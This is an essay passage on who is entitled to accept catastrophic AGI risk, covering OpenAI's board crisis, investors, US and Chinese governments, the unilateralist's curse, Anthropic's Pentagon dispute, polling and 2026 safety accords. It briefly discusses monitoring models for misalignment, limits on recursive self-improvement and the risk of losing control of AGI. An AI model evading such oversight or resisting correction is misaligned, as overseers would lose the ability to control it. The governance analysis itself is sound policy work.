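A board is supposed to correct such mistakes. OpenAI's directors, whose legal duty was to the company's mission, not its investors, dismissed Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of those directors lost their seats. The directors never said they dismissed him over a dangerous model, so the episode doesn't prove that a board can't stop one. But directors who try should expect resistance from employees and investors who stand to lose a lot of money.

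Anthropic has an additional check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Amodei describes as an independent body designed to hold the company to its mission. Trustees with no financial stake are better placed than ordinary directors to give up revenue. But their job is to judge whether Anthropic is keeping to its mission, and the people the mission endangers didn't choose them.

Investors have agreed to the risk only for themselves. Someone who buys $10,000 of shares in a frontier developer gains $90,000 if the company's value grows tenfold. If its model causes a disaster that costs the world a trillion dollars, the shareholder loses $10,000 and other people bear nearly all the rest. Altman seems to recognise the pressure this creates. Basu reports him saying that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". At Meta, ordinary investors couldn't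 decide the matter because Zuckerberg holds most of the votes.

The US government has the strongest legal claim, since it can make one rule for every American company. But an official can't accept a risk on the public's behalf without believing that it exists. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the fear that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). If he tells companies to press ahead, he isn't accepting a 10% chance of catastrophe, because he doesn't think there is one. Basu adds that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, which gives him a personal reason to think the danger is small.

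Congress represents a wider range of opinion than any president, but it has not yet required safety tests of frontier models. Congress "does not pass laws anymore", according to *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* by the journalist Shultz (2026). That is an exaggeration, though Amodei also fears that AI could go from a toy to a country of geniuses in the years it can take to pass a law.

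Legislators also depend on the industry for information. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* examines six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, where 21 people gave about 15 hours of testimony, and finds that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. A senator who heard only this testimony could vote in good faith and still rely mostly on the companies' view of the risk.

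### Whether everyone in danger should have a say

In *After the Revolution?* (1970), the political scientist Robert Dahl discussed the principle that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to take part in that government. The principle explains why people in one town don't vote for the mayor of another, and why it seems wrong for a colonial power to rule people who can't vote it out. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that, taken seriously, the principle would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything, because nobody can know in advance whom a decision will affect. Many people treat that as a reason to reject the principle, but giving everyone a vote is less strange when the decision could kill everyone, since then there is no doubt about who is affected.

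The obvious reply is that no state lets the world vote on its defence. Governments exist partly to protect their own citizens, and a country that needed foreign permission to arm itself couldn't do so if most other countries were hostile. A world vote on AGI would also be unfair in its own way. If governments cast votes in proportion to their populations, China's government would cast about a sixth of them, even though it doesn't let its citizens vote in national elections.

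This is a good argument against a literal world vote. But it supports the right of governments to decide, so a company can rely on it only after a government has decided. Outsiders also have not always had to accept whatever another country does in the name of defence.

In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific, which spread fallout to their territory. France replied that the tests concerned its national defence and that the court had no jurisdiction. The court told France to avoid tests that spread fallout to the two countries while the case went on. France kept testing anyway, but in 1974 it announced that it would move its tests underground, and the court treated the announcement as a binding promise. France kept its nuclear weapons, and Australia and New Zealand had no vote on that, but they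 did get a hearing on the tests that affected them.

People endangered by AGI could similarly demand evidence about the risk, a chance to object, and changes in how developers build it, without claiming a veto over American defence. Bolivia has nothing it could withhold to enforce such a demand, but a few countries do. ASML's machines come from the Netherlands and TSMC's chips from Taiwan, so the Dutch and Taiwanese governments could attach safety conditions to their cooperation if they were willing to anger Washington.

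A citizens' assembly could at least find out what people without such leverage would accept. Before the 2021 climate summit, organisers chose 100 people from around the world by lottery to study climate change and make recommendations. An assembly on AGI could hear from the companies and their critics, then say how much risk its members would accept and what they would want in return. A hundred people can't consent for the rest of humanity, and governments could ignore them, but their answer would be better evidence of what the public would accept than a company's guess.

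### The unilateralist's curse

Letting each AI company decide alone whether the risk is worth taking would be unsafe even if every company were honest and wanted only what was best for humanity. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They considered cases where several people can each take an action that affects everybody, and each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of whether it would do good. If anyone who expects it to do good goes ahead, the most optimistic person effectively makes the decision, and that person is often the one who has made the largest mistake.

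If five companies are considering a training run that is in fact too dangerous, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly deciding to proceed, the chance that at least one proceeds is about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). With ten companies, it is about 89%. A new developer therefore makes the mistake more likely even if it is as careful as the existing ones, which is a problem for the argument that a careful company is justified in joining the race.

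If the five companies voted and followed the majority, they would mistakenly approve a training run only if at least three were wrong at once, which has about a 6% chance. Requiring all five to agree would cut that to about one in 3,000. But if the run were safe and worthwhile, and each company had a 20% chance of wrongly objecting, the unanimity rule would block it 67% of the time. That is another reason not to give every country a veto over AGI.

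Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest several remedies. The companies could share their evidence and reasons before anyone acts. Each could trust its own judgement less, because a company that is alone in wanting to proceed is probably wrong. Or they could all defer to a vote or to an institution with authority over them.

The 67% figure assumes that the companies' errors are independent, but companies read the same research and hire from each other, so they will often be wrong together. If they always made the same judgement, the chance of a mistake would be 20% however many there were. But they also share a commercial reason to proceed, which could make all of them too optimistic, and a vote among them can't correct that bias. Mok quotes Hassabis saying that he and his colleagues had proposed an industry-wide standards body for frontier AI. Such a body could spread evidence about dangers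 quickly, but if only developers sat on it, it would be a poor judge of how much danger the public should accept.

Governments can also wrongly approve a dangerous project. If the US and Chinese governments each had an independent 20% chance of doing so, there would be a 36% chance that at least one of them did. They can reduce that chance by sharing evidence of danger, even if they share nothing else.

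### What the companies say about who should decide

Anthropic wrote in May that the rules for AI will help determine whether it is safe and "whose interests it ultimately serves", and that this responsibility "should rest with democratically elected governments". In September Amodei wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that slowing down would leave more time for public debate. If they mean this, the companies shouldn't decide by themselves how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

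Amodei's proposals have moved closer to that principle over the year. In June he wanted the government to be able to block the release of a dangerous model. That would have left the most important decisions with developers, because a model that helps build its successor can do harm inside the company before its release. In November he added speed limits on recursive self-improvement and a general duty to pace development. He also wrote in June that public concern about AI is "democratic accountability working as it should", and rejected the idea that the industry merely needed better marketing.

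The harder test is whether a company would obey voters who chose something it opposes. If Congress ordered a pause, Anthropic would have to comply, but it could first spend heavily to persuade Congress not to order one. In June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's legislative proposals. A company may argue for its opinions like anyone else, but one that says elected governments should decide ought to be careful about how much it spends to influence them. A legislator could ask each developer to say publicly whether it would support a lawful order to stop, even if China kept going.

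Shultz goes further and argues that the founder of a technology company shouldn't recommend foreign policy to the United States at all. That is too strict, since Amodei knows things about AI that diplomats don't, and officials can ignore his advice. Shultz's objection applies better to decisions that a company makes itself and then presents to governments as settled.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon early in 2026 was about who should set the limits on its models. Anthropic wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision, and mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei wrote that officials had threatened both to label the company a supply-chain risk and to compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law. He called the threats contradictory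 because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

Anthropic kept its limits, and the government made the designation. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately, so Anthropic's refusal didn't leave the armed forces without a frontier model.

Federal courts have since split over the designation, which the government made under two laws. A California court ruled for Anthropic in August, and an appeals court ruled against it on 25 September. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

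The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. An army has good reason to avoid a supplier that could switch off or alter its equipment in wartime. But Amodei's safety proposals depend on a model's owner being able to withdraw it if something goes wrong. Applied widely, the majority's reasoning would encourage the government to prefer models that their developers can no longer correct.

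Anthropic says that responsibility belongs to elected governments, yet it refused one. These positions are compatible partly because declining to supply a service is different from deciding what everyone else may do. The Pentagon could go elsewhere, and it did. The two limits would also have restrained the use of AI, whereas a company that builds AGI puts people at risk who can't opt out. And Amodei never proposed trusting governments completely. He worries that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and wants checks on both.

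The Pentagon also had a point, because a country's military policy shouldn't depend on the conscience of one supplier. Amodei, unlike the generals, doesn't answer to elected politicians. The best solution would have been for Congress to write the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, so that the armed forces obeyed their own legislature and not a contractor.

Anthropic also could not easily have enforced its limits alone. Shultz notes that Amodei said in June he had no idea whether Claude had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. Shultz also thinks Anthropic's distinction between a model that decides to strike and a person who strikes on a model's advice is too weak to matter. The distinction matters more than he allows, because a person can refuse to strike. But a company that can't see how an army uses its model has little way of knowing whether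 anyone refused.

In November Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement resembles one of the limits that Trump's Pentagon had refused to give Anthropic. The government evidently didn't object to every limit of this kind, and may have objected mainly to a company setting it.

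The dispute affects who can be trusted to judge the risk of losing control of AGI, even though it wasn't about that risk. The government has the best legal claim to decide, and it used its power against a company that asked for restraint. Another developer might now hesitate to tell Washington that a model is too dangerous to supply.

### What voters say they want

Americans tend to choose safety over speed when pollsters ask them to choose. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technology. Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The sponsor wants America to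 stay ahead, so it had no obvious reason to seek that result.

About four in five people in the same survey also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. The two answers are compatible, because a country can keep its rules and stay ahead if its lead is long enough. But the question about rules and speed didn't refer to China, and some people may have been thinking of their personal data rather than catastrophe when they answered it.

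An earlier poll asked about competition between countries. YouGov surveyed about 1,000 Americans in June 2024 for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation. According to Time, three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The wording favoured that answer, since few people will say they oppose being careful. The question also described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so someone worried about China could have chosen it for that reason.

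By October 2026, AP-NORC had published a poll titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The finding is a clear sign of unease, but a person can think AI is moving too fast and still not want the United States to slow down alone. A legislator can't tell from the finding whether people fear the pace of AI more than they fear slowing down alone.

How the rivalry is described might change people's answers. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested this in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), using a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Respondents read a nationalist message about competing with China, a message about the dangers of an arms race, an appeal to common humanity, or, in the control group, none of these. All of them then said how far they agreed with two statements: that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind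 China, even if this made an arms race worse, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

On average people agreed weakly with both, and the messages made little difference. However, the group that read about the dangers of an arms race preferred cooperation to military investment. This is mild evidence that voters don't simply repeat the story they hear, but the survey was done before ChatGPT, when few people had strong feelings about AI. One paragraph in a survey is also a much weaker influence than two years of speeches and advertising.

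None of these questions is about the bargain that a racing company makes on people's behalf. Pollsters could come closer by asking, for example, whether people would let the chance of an AI catastrophe rise from 7% to 10% if that cut the chance of authoritarian dominance from 15% to 5%. They would have to explain both dangers fairly and try several sets of numbers, because people answer differently when the odds change. They would also have to poll people outside the United States, because even a large American majority in favour would show only that Americans accept the risk for themselves.

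### What governments and companies have agreed

No government has yet approved a level of catastrophic risk from AGI, though regulators do approve levels of risk for other technologies. Under American aviation guidance, a failure that could destroy an airliner must be extremely improbable, which means a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. A public body chose that figure in advance, and manufacturers have to show that they meet it. Amodei proposed a regulator, modelled on the one for aviation, to block AI models that present "unacceptable risks", but he didn't suggest where the limit should be.

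The White House came closest to a national decision on 29 September 2026, when Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and misalignment, and keeps them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor checks them again. Finally, an independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

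The Accord could improve safety, particularly at companies that had no outside auditor. But it creates no new legal requirements, and company directors still make the final decision. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). This gives companies a duty to be safe, but in practice it also lets them decide what is safe enough. Amodei, who had said that elected governments should hold this responsibility, signed the Accord and called it "a start".

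Four days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits". By mid-November neither had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report, or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

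The channel could still prevent a crisis, and it could help with the unilateralist's curse if the two governments used it to share evidence of danger. But Trump doesn't seem to want a broader agreement, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

In the United States, only the states have made binding rules aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers. An Illinois law adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Anthropic supported all three. These laws let a state punish a company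 that hides its safety rules or, in Illinois, avoids an audit, but the company still chooses how much risk its rules allow. The White House has proposed a framework that would override state AI laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists the framework as not yet enacted.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI must define in advance how much large-scale risk they will accept, and must not proceed with a model that exceeds that limit. Each company writes its own criteria for the limit, though officials can challenge them.

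Campaigners have proposed reversing the burden of proof. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, though their signatures don't amount to a public vote. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute, a campaigning organisation, released the same month, 64% wanted no superhuman AI until developers had proved it safe, or none at all. The statement doesn't specify which public would have to agree or how to establish that it had.

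Some campaigners are now trying to build that support. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would involve more governments than any of the other agreements. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said nations should agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China and governments that represent most of the world's people, so countries that only bear the risk could question those that create it. But Burnham hasn't proposed a maximum level of risk, and some countries that only bear the risk, such as Bolivia,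 aren't G20 members.
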